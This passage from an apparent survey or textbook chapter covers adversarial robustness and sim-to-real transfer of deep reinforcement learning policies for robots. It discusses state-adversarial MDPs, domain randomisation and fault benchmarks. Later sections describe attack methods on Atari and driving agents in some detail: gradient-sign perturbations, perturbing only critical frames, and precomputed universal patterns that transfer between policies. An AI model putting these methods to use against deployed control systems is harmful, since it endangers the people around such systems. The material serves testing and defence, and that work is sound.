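If λ is −0.05, an initial difference of 0.001 nearly disappears within 100 steps. If λ is +0.05, it grows about 150-fold over the same number of steps, to 0.15. Both kinds of behaviour appeared in the experiments. With some policies, the rewards converged again after a small disturbance. But in one walking task, a policy that performed well on average could lose much of its total reward after a single small push, depending on its exact size. These experiments disturbed the simulated robot itself, not its observations, but a brief false observation can have a similar effect because it can cause a wrong action that leaves the robot in a slightly different state.

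The most harmful adversary may leave some steps undisturbed, because the consequences matter more than the immediate change in action. Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which one end state is worth +1 and another −1. The best and worst routes both pass through the same square and move right from it. An adversary that forced a different move at every square would divert the agent from the worst route there, so to do the most damage it has to leave that move unchanged.

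In Walker2d, perturbations that changed the robot's immediate action as much as possible lowered its score by only about 3 per cent, no more than random noise did. Perturbations that steered it towards actions with a low estimated future return lowered its score by 80 per cent.

### The state-adversarial decision process

To study this problem mathematically, Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting in a world it can fully observe. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a set B(s) for each state s, which contains every false state that an adversary may show the agent. It might contain all observations within ε of the true one, for instance. Each step then works as follows:

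1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state depend on the action and the true state s.

The adversary changes only what the agent observes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this from the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the true state but the environment may respond in the worst possible way, for example because the floor has become slippery. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a policy that chooses similar actions in similar states has some protection against false observations, but not necessarily against changes in the environment, because those come after the agent has chosen its action.

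The state-adversarial model also differs from the partially observable decision process, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. A partially observable process can therefore describe a noisy sensor, but not an adversary who picks the worst reading each time. However, the state-adversarial model assumes that an undisturbed agent would observe the full state, which a robot with a camera does not. It remains the usual framework, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it.

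#### Finding the worst adversary

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible adversary satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) E[r + γṼ(s′)], with the minimum over all ŝ in B(s) and the sum over all actions a

The minimum gives the adversary a decision problem in which its actions are the false states it can show and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is an ordinary Markov decision process, so finding the worst adversary is a reinforcement learning problem. An adversary can learn by trial and error to cause a small mistake now that leads to a large one later. They also prove that the adversary gains nothing by acting at random, since one of its best strategies always shows the same false state in the same situation.

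#### Why there may be no best policy

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that such a policy may not exist when there is an adversary.

Three places form a ring, and the agent can either stay where it is or move to the next place. It earns 1 point for leaving place 1 or for staying in place 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can make any place look like any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

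| Policy | Return without an adversary (places 1, 2, 3) | Return with the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Choose at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |

The first policy performs perfectly without an adversary, but the agent always does the wrong thing when an adversary makes place 1 look like place 2, and places 2 and 3 look like place 1. The other three policies don't depend on observations, so the adversary can't affect them.

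Choosing at random is better than always staying if the agent starts in place 1, and worse if it starts in place 2 or 3. No memoryless policy can match the better of the two from every starting place. To earn 100 from places 2 and 3, the agent must stay every time, whatever the adversary shows it, so it also stays in place 1, where it earns nothing. A designer who knows how often the agent starts in each place can rank policies by their average return. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying averages 67 and choosing at random averages 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at policies that use the agent's history, which could include information from before the latest false observation.

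#### How much return the agent can lose

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance, D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a perturbation changes an A3C policy's probabilities from 60 and 40 per cent to 53 and 47, D is 0.07. For DQN, D is 0 if the best action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The theorem is

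largest loss of return from any state ≤ α × largest D from any allowed perturbation in any state

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward.

The published constant is slightly too small. The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that compares the returns of any two policies. Zhang and colleagues leave out a division by 1 − γ in one of the theorem's two terms. Restoring it gives α = 2/(1 − γ)² × the largest absolute reward. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier rises by only 1 per cent, from 19,802 to 20,000.

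The horizon is squared because the perturbation can change the action at any step within it, and each changed action can affect the rewards of about as many steps after it. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is roughly 100 steps.

The limit is extremely loose. The corridor robot's largest reward is 10, so α is 200,000, but its return always lies between −1 and 10, so it can't lose more than 11 points. The theorem is therefore informative only if D stays below 0.000055 in every state. For DQN, it guarantees no loss if no allowed perturbation can change the robot's action in any state, but it is no help if even one action can change. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies the same loss under the same kind of perturbation. The theorem is more useful for training than for predicting losses, because it gives a reason to penalise large changes in a policy's action probabilities.

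### Why networks are so sensitive

Researchers have proposed several causes of this sensitivity. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention high-dimensional inputs, strong dependence on local gradients, and reliance on test data that resembles the training data. Small action gaps are another candidate. In the linear case these causes all fit into one condition, since an action flips when

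ε(|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) > action gap

The number of inputs determines the number of terms on the left, and the features the network relies on determine the size of each term. The network could have learned to keep those terms small only from its training data.

High-dimensional input clearly helps an adversary, but attacks can also succeed against systems with far fewer inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest perturbations lowered the score of a simulated humanoid with 376 inputs by 83 per cent and that of Walker2d, with 17 inputs, by 80 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tasks and budgets differed somewhat, but it suggests that reducing the number of sensors would not by itself make a robot safe.

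There is better evidence that networks rely on features that predict well in training but are easy to disturb. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most harmful perturbation looked to a person like a pattern unrelated to either digit, so the classifier must have relied on more than the shapes a person would use. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations calculated for one policy often worked on others, even those trained with a different algorithm. This would rarely happen if each network had its own random flaws, so it is more likely that the policies had learned to use some of the same fragile features.

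Small action gaps explain why actions flip so often. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that during a typical DQN run on Atari, a single training update changes the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states. These flips come from changes to the weights, not the input, but they suggest that many actions are nearly tied. They also do less harm than one might expect, and even help the agent explore. If two actions are truly almost equally good, choosing the worse one once loses almost no reward. Small gaps therefore explain frequent flips better than they explain large losses. A large loss requires repeated mistakes, an irreversible mistake, or a network that estimates a much smaller gap between the actions than the true one.

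Training doesn't correct these weaknesses because the training data is narrow, but adding just any variety is not enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the perturbations used later to test them. The fast gradient sign method still caused errors on 86 or 90 per cent of images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89 per cent for a network trained without noise. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so the training images almost never contained the aligned patterns that cause errors.

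## Judging the policy under real sensors and ordinary faults

Random noise does far less harm than an equally large perturbation chosen by an adversary, and adversarial perturbations need separate tests. But ordinary faults can also be large or systematic. Knocking a robot's camera sideways changes every pixel at once, and a real camera image differs from a simulated one almost everywhere.

### An arm that failed on camera images

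Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*, trained a DQN to move one arm of a Baxter robot to a target. The arm moved in a vertical plane using three joints, and the network could increase, decrease or hold the angle of each joint, for nine actions in total. The network received only images, which during training came from a simple program that drew the arm as a flat figure on a white background, with a blue spot for the target. The policy gained a point whenever the hand moved closer to the spot and lost one whenever it moved away.

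After 3 million training steps, the policy the researchers chose for the real robot brought the hand within 16 centimetres of the target in 49.5 per cent of 200 simulated attempts. For the real test, they put a white sheet behind the arm and adjusted the camera and cropping to match the simulated images as closely as they could, but the arm never reached the target.

Next, they kept the real arm and the same network but replaced the camera images with ones the simulator drew from the arm's measured joint angles. The success rate returned to roughly its level in simulation, though they gave no exact figure.

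The two tests on the real arm differed only in the observations given to the policy. If the motors had been too slow or imprecise for the policy, the arm would have failed with the drawings as well, so the camera images must have caused the failure. The test does not show whether the camera angle, the colours or the shape of the arm caused it. It is also weak evidence about faster tasks, in which motor errors could matter more. But anyone with a simulator can use the same swap to find out whether a failure on hardware comes from the sensors or the motors.

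### Moving a policy from simulation to a real arm

James and Johns (2016), in *3D Simulation for Robot Arm Control with Deep Q-Learning*, tried to make the simulator look more like the laboratory. Their DQN controlled an arm with seven degrees of freedom (six joints and a gripper) and had to find a cube, grasp it and lift it 30 centimetres. Each action turned one joint by one degree or opened or closed the gripper.

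In simulation, a policy trained only from one starting position succeeded in 2 per cent of 50 episodes when the start varied, while a policy trained with varied starts succeeded in 52 per cent. James and Johns then built a 3D copy of the real scene, trained another policy in it, and ran that policy on the real arm without further training. The gripper moved straight to the cube but rarely closed. When they started the arm with the cube already in its grip, it lifted the cube. They suggest that the gripper leaves less room for error because it either closes or doesn't, whereas the arm can correct a slightly wrong movement at the next step.

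A policy can also continue learning on the real robot, but ordinary fine-tuning may overwrite useful features from simulation. Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016), in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, avoided this with a progressive network, which they trained with A3C to reach for a target with a Jaco arm:

1. They trained a first network, or column, in simulation and then froze its weights.
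2. They added a smaller second column for the real robot. Each of its layers receives the output of its own previous layer and of the corresponding layer in the frozen column.
3. They copied the first column's output weights, so the new policy initially acted exactly like the simulated one. Otherwise the robot might never have earned a reward to learn from.
4. They trained only the second column on the real arm.

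A layer h in the second column calculates

hᵢ = max(0, W hᵢ₋₁ + U h′ᵢ₋₁)

where h′ is the frozen column, and W and U are the new weights. If a feature from simulation is useful, training can increase its weight in U. If it is misleading, training can reduce that weight to zero without damaging the original.

The first column needed about 50 million steps, which took 24 hours in simulation. Rusu and colleagues calculated that this would take 53 days of continuous running on the real arm. The second column trained on the arm for about four hours and reached 34 points per episode, where a good policy averages just over 30. In the same time, a network trained from scratch scored nothing. Fine-tuning the first column also scored lower than the progressive network. The robot comparison involved few runs, but simulated tests support it. In 300 training runs for each of four changes in colour or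 viewpoint, progressive networks scored higher than fine-tuned ones and depended less on the choice of settings.

### Domain randomisation

Instead of making one simulation as accurate as possible, domain randomisation trains the policy in many different versions of it:

1. The builder lists what may differ between the simulator and the robot, such as lighting, camera position, friction and delay.
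2. Each factor gets a range that should include its real value.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value from every range. It keeps the camera position until the episode ends, because a real camera stays put, but draws new image noise for every frame.
4. The policy trains as usual. If it relies on one exact camera position, it fails in most episodes, so training favours features that work across the whole range.

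Zhang and colleagues randomised their drawings of the Baxter arm by adding noise of up to ±0.1 to each pixel value. They also shifted the image by −23 to 7 pixels along one axis and −40 to 20 along the other, and made the arm's links between 4.2 per cent shorter and 12.5 per cent longer. One episode might have a shift of −5 and 12 pixels and links that are 3 per cent too long, with fresh noise in every frame.

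They trained five policies, each with one more source of variation than the last, and tested each one in every setting. The table gives success rates in per cent after 3 million steps.

| Variation in training | Tested with none | + noise | + starting pose | + image shift | + link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| + noise | 50.5 | 49.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
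| + starting pose | 32.0 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| + image shift | 13.5 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| + link length | 13.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |

Noise made no difference even to the policy trained without it, but a new starting pose cut that policy's success from 53 to 14 per cent. Training with all four variations raised success in the hardest setting from 8.5 to 19 per cent, but lowered it in the plain setting from 51 to 13. Too little training probably caused some of this loss, since the fully randomised policy reached 27 per cent in its own setting after 6.35 million steps. Zhang and colleagues tested only the noise-trained policy with the real camera, so we don't know whether training with more variation would have made it work.

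Some variations are useful only if the policy has memory. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, used PPO to train a policy that steers both a flying and a four-legged robot. They then trained it further while varying several factors:

- Each moving obstacle had a 30 per cent chance of disappearing from the observation.
- Observations arrived up to 0.1 seconds late, and actions took effect up to 0.04 seconds late.
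- The strength of the speed controller's response varied by 40 per cent in either direction.
- Random noise affected the measured distances and speeds.

This raised the success rate of a policy with two seconds of memory from 90.5 to 94.1 per cent under these faults. The same procedure lowered the success rate of a simpler policy, which used only the current observation, from 92.9 to 77.3 per cent. The simpler policy could not use earlier observations to infer that an obstacle had vanished or a reading was late, which may explain the drop.

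#### An office robot with real photographs

Kulhánek, Derner and Babuška (2020), in *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined domain randomisation with real images. They first trained an actor-critic agent with an LSTM in a simulator that placed bookshelves, chairs and cabinets at random along the walls of an office and changed the layout every 50 episodes. A wheeled robot then photographed a real office from points 20 centimetres apart, facing four directions at each point. The agent continued training by moving through these photographs instead of driving. It received a picture of its goal and had to decide when to stop.

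In 30 trials, the real robot stopped within 0.3 metres and 30 degrees of the goal 26 times (86.7 per cent). With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 70 and 95 per cent. The policy succeeded on 93.3 per cent of the same 30 tasks using the stored photographs, so moving to a real robot lowered the success rate only slightly, if at all.

The photographs contributed more to this result than the randomised simulation did. In 1,000 test runs on the photographs, the agent succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time with simulated pre-training and 88.3 per cent without it. The robot moved only between grid points in the office where it had trained, so the experiment shows that a policy can cope with a real camera in a familiar room, but not that it could navigate a new one.

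### Maps and networks in real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested unfamiliar rooms directly. They took a robot to six homes it had never been in and asked it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It had to stop within a metre of one. They compared three designs over 60 episodes each:

- The classical design builds a map, marks any objects it recognises, and drives to the nearest unexplored area until the goal appears.
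- The modular design uses the same map and planner, but a learned policy chooses where to explore. A robot looking for a couch can therefore head for the likeliest room.
- The end-to-end design uses one network to turn camera images, depth and position into movements.

| Design | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10, in one home |
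| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end policy fell from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in real homes, but those numbers come from different versions of the policy. The version they ran in all the homes scored only 48 per cent in simulation, partly because it used an object recogniser trained on real photographs. The fall from 48 to 23 per cent is still large, whereas the other two designs did slightly better in real homes than in simulation.

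The comparison does not show how well reinforcement learning works, because the end-to-end policy in the homes had learned only by imitation, while the modular design's exploration policy was trained with reinforcement learning. A similar end-to-end version with added reinforcement learning scored 61 per cent in simulation but succeeded in only one of ten real episodes, compared with three of ten for imitation alone. Gervet and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can fit the simulator too closely, though a difference of two episodes could easily be chance.

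The modular policy transferred well because it receives a map, and a map of a real flat looks much like a map of a simulated one. Builders can also replace the object recogniser without retraining the policy, which helps because a recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy scale in simulation but only 0.10 on real images. The main weakness is that sensor errors lead to errors in the map. The depth camera caused five of the modular design's six failures, for example when mirrors or television screens reflected the room.

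The classical design needs no training to explore, and engineers can see why it chose a route. But it searches the same way for a toilet as for a couch, and it once detoured through the kitchen on its way to a couch. Its success rate was 10 points lower than the modular design's, a gap of six episodes, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

An end-to-end policy needs the least equipment and engineering. Kulhánek and colleagues' office robot chose its actions from one ordinary camera, without depth or position data, and they reported about 50 milliseconds per decision even on a small onboard computer. Such a policy can also use details that a map leaves out. For an unfamiliar home, the 2022 results favour a map with a learned explorer, provided the robot has a good depth sensor and knows its position. Domain randomisation might close the gap for end-to-end policies, but Gervet and colleagues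 considered varying the appearance of whole houses widely enough to be an open problem.

### How to test for ordinary faults

Builders can choose faults and severities from several existing tests. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested indoor navigation in simulation, and *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) added faults in depth cameras. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Zlotnikov and colleagues, whose models steer a robot to follow a moving person, disturbed the robot's motion instead of its images.

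| Fault | How to imitate it | Severity in published tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, low light, dirty lens | Filter every image | Five levels | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| Narrower view | Reduce the camera's field of view | From 79 to 39.5 degrees | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| Blocked lens | Put a black disc in the middle of the image | Adjustable from 0 to 1 | Jiang and colleagues |
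| Lost frames | Replace random images with black ones | Adjustable from 0 to 1 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Bad depth readings | Add noise or delete readings, as glass would | Adjustable from 0 to 1 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Late observations | Give the policy an older reading | Up to 0.1 seconds | Xu and colleagues |
| Shifted camera | Turn the camera or move it back | 2 to 10 degrees, or up to twice the distance | Fei and colleagues |
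| Pushes | Move the robot after each command | 16, 24, 32 and 48 per cent of a step | Zlotnikov and colleagues |

A sensible test starts with a clean run and then adds one fault at a time at four or five levels, including the level the builder has measured on the real robot. Each faulty run should have the same start, goal and random seed as a clean one. A second clean run shows how much the results vary without faults. When Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their clean run, success changed by less than one point. If the builder also trains with faults, some kinds of fault should appear only in the test, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend.

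The number of episodes determines how small a drop in success rate the test can detect. At a success rate near 90 per cent, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points for 30 episodes, ±6 for 100, ±1.8 for 1,100 and ±0.6 for 10,000. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used about 1,100 episodes per fault, and Xu and colleagues used 10,000. Trials on real robots rarely run for more than a few dozen episodes, so they can detect only large drops, and researchers have to look for smaller ones in simulation.

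The success rate alone does not explain a failure, so the log should also include:

- the path length and the number of collisions
- the closest the robot came to its goal
- whether it stopped too early, or reached the goal and didn't stop
- how sharply its speed changed from one decision to the next
- the time of every observation and action
- the observation stream itself, so that the builder can replay it through another policy.

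Builders should report both how many percentage points a policy's success rate drops under a fault and what share of its original success rate remains. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, heavy image noise lowered the success rate of a policy that drives to given coordinates by 31 points, and that of a policy that searches for objects by only 22. But the object-search policy had succeeded in only 31 per cent of episodes without the noise, so it kept less than a third of its successes, while the coordinate policy kept two-thirds.

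### Damaged images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agents with DD-PPO on clean images and tested them in unfamiliar apartments. The table gives success rates, in per cent, at the highest severity. The agents that drove to given coordinates also had a sensor for their position and heading.

| Fault | To coordinates, colour camera | To coordinates, colour and depth | To an object, colour camera |
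|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 |
| Motion blur | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 |
| Out of focus | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| Noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Narrower view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 |
| Dirt on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 |
| One turning direction fails | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 |

A depth camera protected performance on the first task almost completely, but the depth images stayed clean, so this shows only the benefit of a second sensor that still works. When an agent had to find an object, every image fault cut its success to about a third or less, because it had to recognise the object as well as avoid the walls. These agents also often stopped in the wrong place. With the camera out of focus and the robot drifting sideways, perfect stopping decisions would have raised their success by 14 points.

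The broken motor reduced performance the most, although the task was still possible. A robot that turns 30 degrees at a time can replace one left turn with eleven right turns. The agents had never needed to do this in training, and most of them failed.

Tests of image recognition don't predict these results. Noise lowered a standard classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 7.8 per cent and dirt lowered it to 19.7 per cent, but dirt was much worse than noise for the agent with a colour camera.

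Jiang and colleagues found a different ranking of faults when they tested seven newer agents. Dirt, lens flare and poor focus reduced success by only about 6 or 7 per cent on average. Low light combined with sensor noise was the worst fault for agents that used only a colour camera, reducing success by about 30 per cent for two of them. The two tests differ in severity, agents and tasks, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested darkness without extra noise. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which faults will most affect another robot.

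In both tests, a second source of information helped. When random images went black in Jiang and colleagues' tests, success fell by 22 to 27 per cent for agents with only a colour camera. Of two agents that also used depth, one lost 15 per cent and the other lost nothing. The most robust agent, VLFM, kept an average of 94 per cent of its fault-free success across the image faults. It builds its map from depth and uses a model pre-trained on varied real images to decide where to look.

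### Moved cameras and new starting positions

Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models in simulated arm tasks. Most models succeeded in more than 85 per cent of unchanged episodes, but moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose often made them fail.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
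| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 75.8 |

A wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view stays useful when somebody moves the main camera, which watches the whole scene. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of episodes when the main camera was blacked out. RIPT-VLA, which used reinforcement learning after imitation, had almost the same weaknesses as OpenVLA-OFT, so reinforcement learning did not solve the problem by itself.

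Some apparent robustness came from ignoring the instructions. Rewording them did relatively little harm to several models, but on one set of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

These weaknesses depend heavily on the training data and are now less severe. Fei and colleagues raised one model's success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, but its success rate with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model trained on the original demonstrations. The model succeeded in 96.2 per cent of episodes with a new starting pose and 87.8 per cent across all seven kinds of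 change, but moved cameras remained a problem.

### Missed obstacles and late readings

Xu and colleagues took a policy trained in clean simulation and tested it in rooms full of moving obstacles, adding faults one at a time and all together. The policy receives distances and obstacle positions instead of images, so these faults represent errors by the software that processes the sensor data. Hiding 30 per cent of the moving obstacles from the policy lowered its success rate by more than 5 points. Noise, late observations, late actions and a changed motor response each lowered it by about 1 to 3 points. All the faults together lowered it by more than 10 points, or more than 15 in the most crowded room, and made the robot's speed changes about 2.5 times as large.

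Short delays did little harm because the robot doesn't travel far during them. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, it moves 20 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. If it makes only two decisions per second, it can travel a metre between them, so a faster robot would need to make decisions proportionally more often. The policy trained on these faults succeeded 94.1 per cent of the time at 50 decisions per second, 93.2 at ten and 91.1 at five, but 84.7 at two.

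### Robots pushed off course

Slopes, worn wheels and wind change how the robot moves, so the camera images are accurate but the robot isn't where its commands should have taken it. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested three models under these conditions over 2,102 episodes. The table shows the share of its clean success that each model lost at the highest severity.

| Disturbance | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
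|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push in one direction | 66% | 47% | 59% |
| Steady turn to one side while moving | 54% | 7% | 80% |
| Gusts in varying directions | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Sudden turn that hides the person at once | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| The same turn spread over several images | 69% | 44% | 90% |

Suddenly losing sight of the person was the worst fault for all three models. The ranking of the other faults depended on the model, so testing only a steady turn would have made LightNav-0 look almost immune. Gusts did less harm than a constant push of the same nominal strength, probably because pushes in different directions partly cancel out.

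Sideways drift lowered success only from 98.8 to 95.7 per cent in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests. The drift was about 17 per cent of each step, close to the weakest push Zlotnikov and colleagues used. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' robot also had a sensor that always gave the direction of a fixed goal, so it could correct its course at the next step. A robot following a person has to find the goal again in its camera image.

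### Faults in combination

If two faults act independently, each should remove the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' colour-camera agent kept 76.8 per cent of its successes with the camera out of focus and 96.9 per cent with sideways drift. If these faults act independently, the agent's success rate with both present should be 73.5 per cent. The measured rate was 74.3 per cent.

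Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes and found that combinations were consistently worse than this rule predicts. They often paired two changes to the same image, such as lighting and noise, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues paired an image fault with a motion fault. Builders can't safely estimate the combined effect of two image faults from separate tests, so they should also test combinations that are likely to occur, such as darkness and sensor noise.

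## Testing the policy against worst-case perturbations

Ordinary faults rarely hit a policy's weakest point. In a worst-case test, the builder searches for the perturbation that does the most damage within fixed limits. The result means little unless those limits are clear before the test begins.

### What the adversary may know, change and want

A white-box adversary has the policy's weights and can calculate gradients. A black-box adversary doesn't have the weights, but may be able to send observations to the policy and record its actions, or train a similar policy and hope that a perturbation that fools one also fools the other. The most restricted adversary sees the policy's observations but not its actions.

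Wu and colleagues list five things an adversary can target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. Tests of a trained policy mostly change its observations, though some change the robot's mass or add an opponent.

The adversary's budget covers the size of each change, the number of frames it may alter, and whether it may alter old ones. A DQN agent acts on four stacked frames, so a perturbation calculated for the whole stack changes three frames that are already in the robot's memory. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) argue that this is unrealistic, because an adversary who can rewrite the memory doesn't need carefully calculated perturbations.

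Most tests try to minimize the policy's return, but a real adversary might want to cause a particular behavior. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the example of making a self-driving car slow down at a particular crossing to cause a traffic jam. This might barely reduce the car's return, so a test that measures only return would miss the attack.

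### The 2017 comparison of DQN, TRPO and A3C

Huang and colleagues tested policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They compared DQN and A3C with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. All three methods used the same network design. For each game and method, the researchers trained five policies from different random initial weights and kept up to three of the best. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, they kept only one. Each reported score is an average over ten plays of the game.

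The perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method, with three ways of measuring the budget for n inputs:

- Each input may change by at most ε.
- The square root of the sum of squared changes may be at most ε√n.
- The sum of the absolute changes may be at most εn.

Changing every input by exactly ε reaches all three limits, but the second and third also let the adversary concentrate its changes. Suppose a policy has four inputs that affect the action gap with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The adversary can shift the gap by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6, under the first limit, by 0.69 under the second, and by 1.2 under the third, where it changes only the first input. In the experiments, perturbations under the third limit also did the most damage for the same ε, although they changed a few pixels by amounts a person could notice.

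An ε of 0.001 was often enough to halve the score under the first limit. Perturbations also transferred between policies. They did less damage than white-box perturbations when calculated on a policy trained by the same method from different starting weights, and less still when that policy was trained by a different method. But in most games, transferred perturbations still lowered the score significantly, especially with a larger ε. Under the third limit, they were nearly as harmful as white-box perturbations for most combinations of game and method. Keeping a robot's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an adversary can train a policy in the same simulator.

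Huang and colleagues also found that DQN was more fragile than the other two methods, particularly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The evidence for this ranking is thin. The comparison included at most twelve DQN policies, and playing ten episodes with each reduces the effect of luck on the scores but not on the training. If the three methods were equally fragile and chance decided which did worst in each game, one of them would still come last in at least three of the four games a third of the time. This calculation doesn't account for how large the differences were.

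Later comparisons only partly agree. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of five games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially fragile. Because A3C usually scores higher, they suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, but the two methods also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Tekgul and Marchal tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on three games. With ε at 0.01, their perturbations completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent playing Freeway. DQN may well be somewhat more fragile than A3C on Atari, but neither is safe, and this ranking is not a good reason to choose A3C for a robot.

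### Disturbing only the critical moments

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. In Pong, this wastes most of the effort, because it doesn't matter which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin and colleagues therefore perturbed a frame only when the agent had a strong preference between its actions:

c = highest action probability − lowest action probability

The adversary acts when c exceeds a threshold. For DQN, a softmax first turns the action values into probabilities.

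For the corridor robot three steps from its dock, c is 0.06, because a wrong move makes little difference. Suppose instead that the robot is at the end of the north corridor and knows where it is. A left turn is worth 9.67, while a right turn takes it through the fire door and is worth −1. Here c is 0.37, so an adversary with a threshold of 0.2 would leave the robot alone for most of its journey and disturb it only at this turn, which it can't undo.

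Lin and colleagues also chose each perturbation to make the agent take the action it rated worst, whereas Huang and colleagues' method only pushes it away from the best. Averaged over five games, perturbing 25 per cent of the frames lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them. A tester who spreads a limited number of perturbations evenly over an episode will therefore underestimate the damage the same number could do.

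### One pattern for every frame

An adversary may not have time to calculate a new perturbation for each frame. Tekgul and Marchal calculated a single pattern in advance. They recorded one episode, kept the frames in which the choice of action mattered most, and adjusted the pattern until it changed the agent's action in 95 per cent of those frames or the program reached its limit on attempts. They then added the same pattern to every observation the agent received in new episodes.

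Adding a fixed perturbation pattern with ε at 0.004 or more cut the return by over half in every combination of game and training method. Random noise of the same size had little effect. Calculating a new perturbation for each stack of frames was more harmful than using the fixed pattern, but it required changing frames already in memory. The fixed pattern took up to a few minutes to prepare and then 0.027 milliseconds to apply, while a new game frame arrived every 17 milliseconds.

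Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in a DQN agent that drove a simulated car. Over the first 500 frames, the agent earned 571 points undisturbed and about 600 with random noise, but only 6 when the researchers perturbed every frame with ε at 0.05. They also made fixed perturbation patterns without using the network's weights. A pattern based on the 12 most critical of the first 60 frames reduced the score to 30, while one based on the 12 least critical reduced it to 303. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that a few moments matter much more than the rest.

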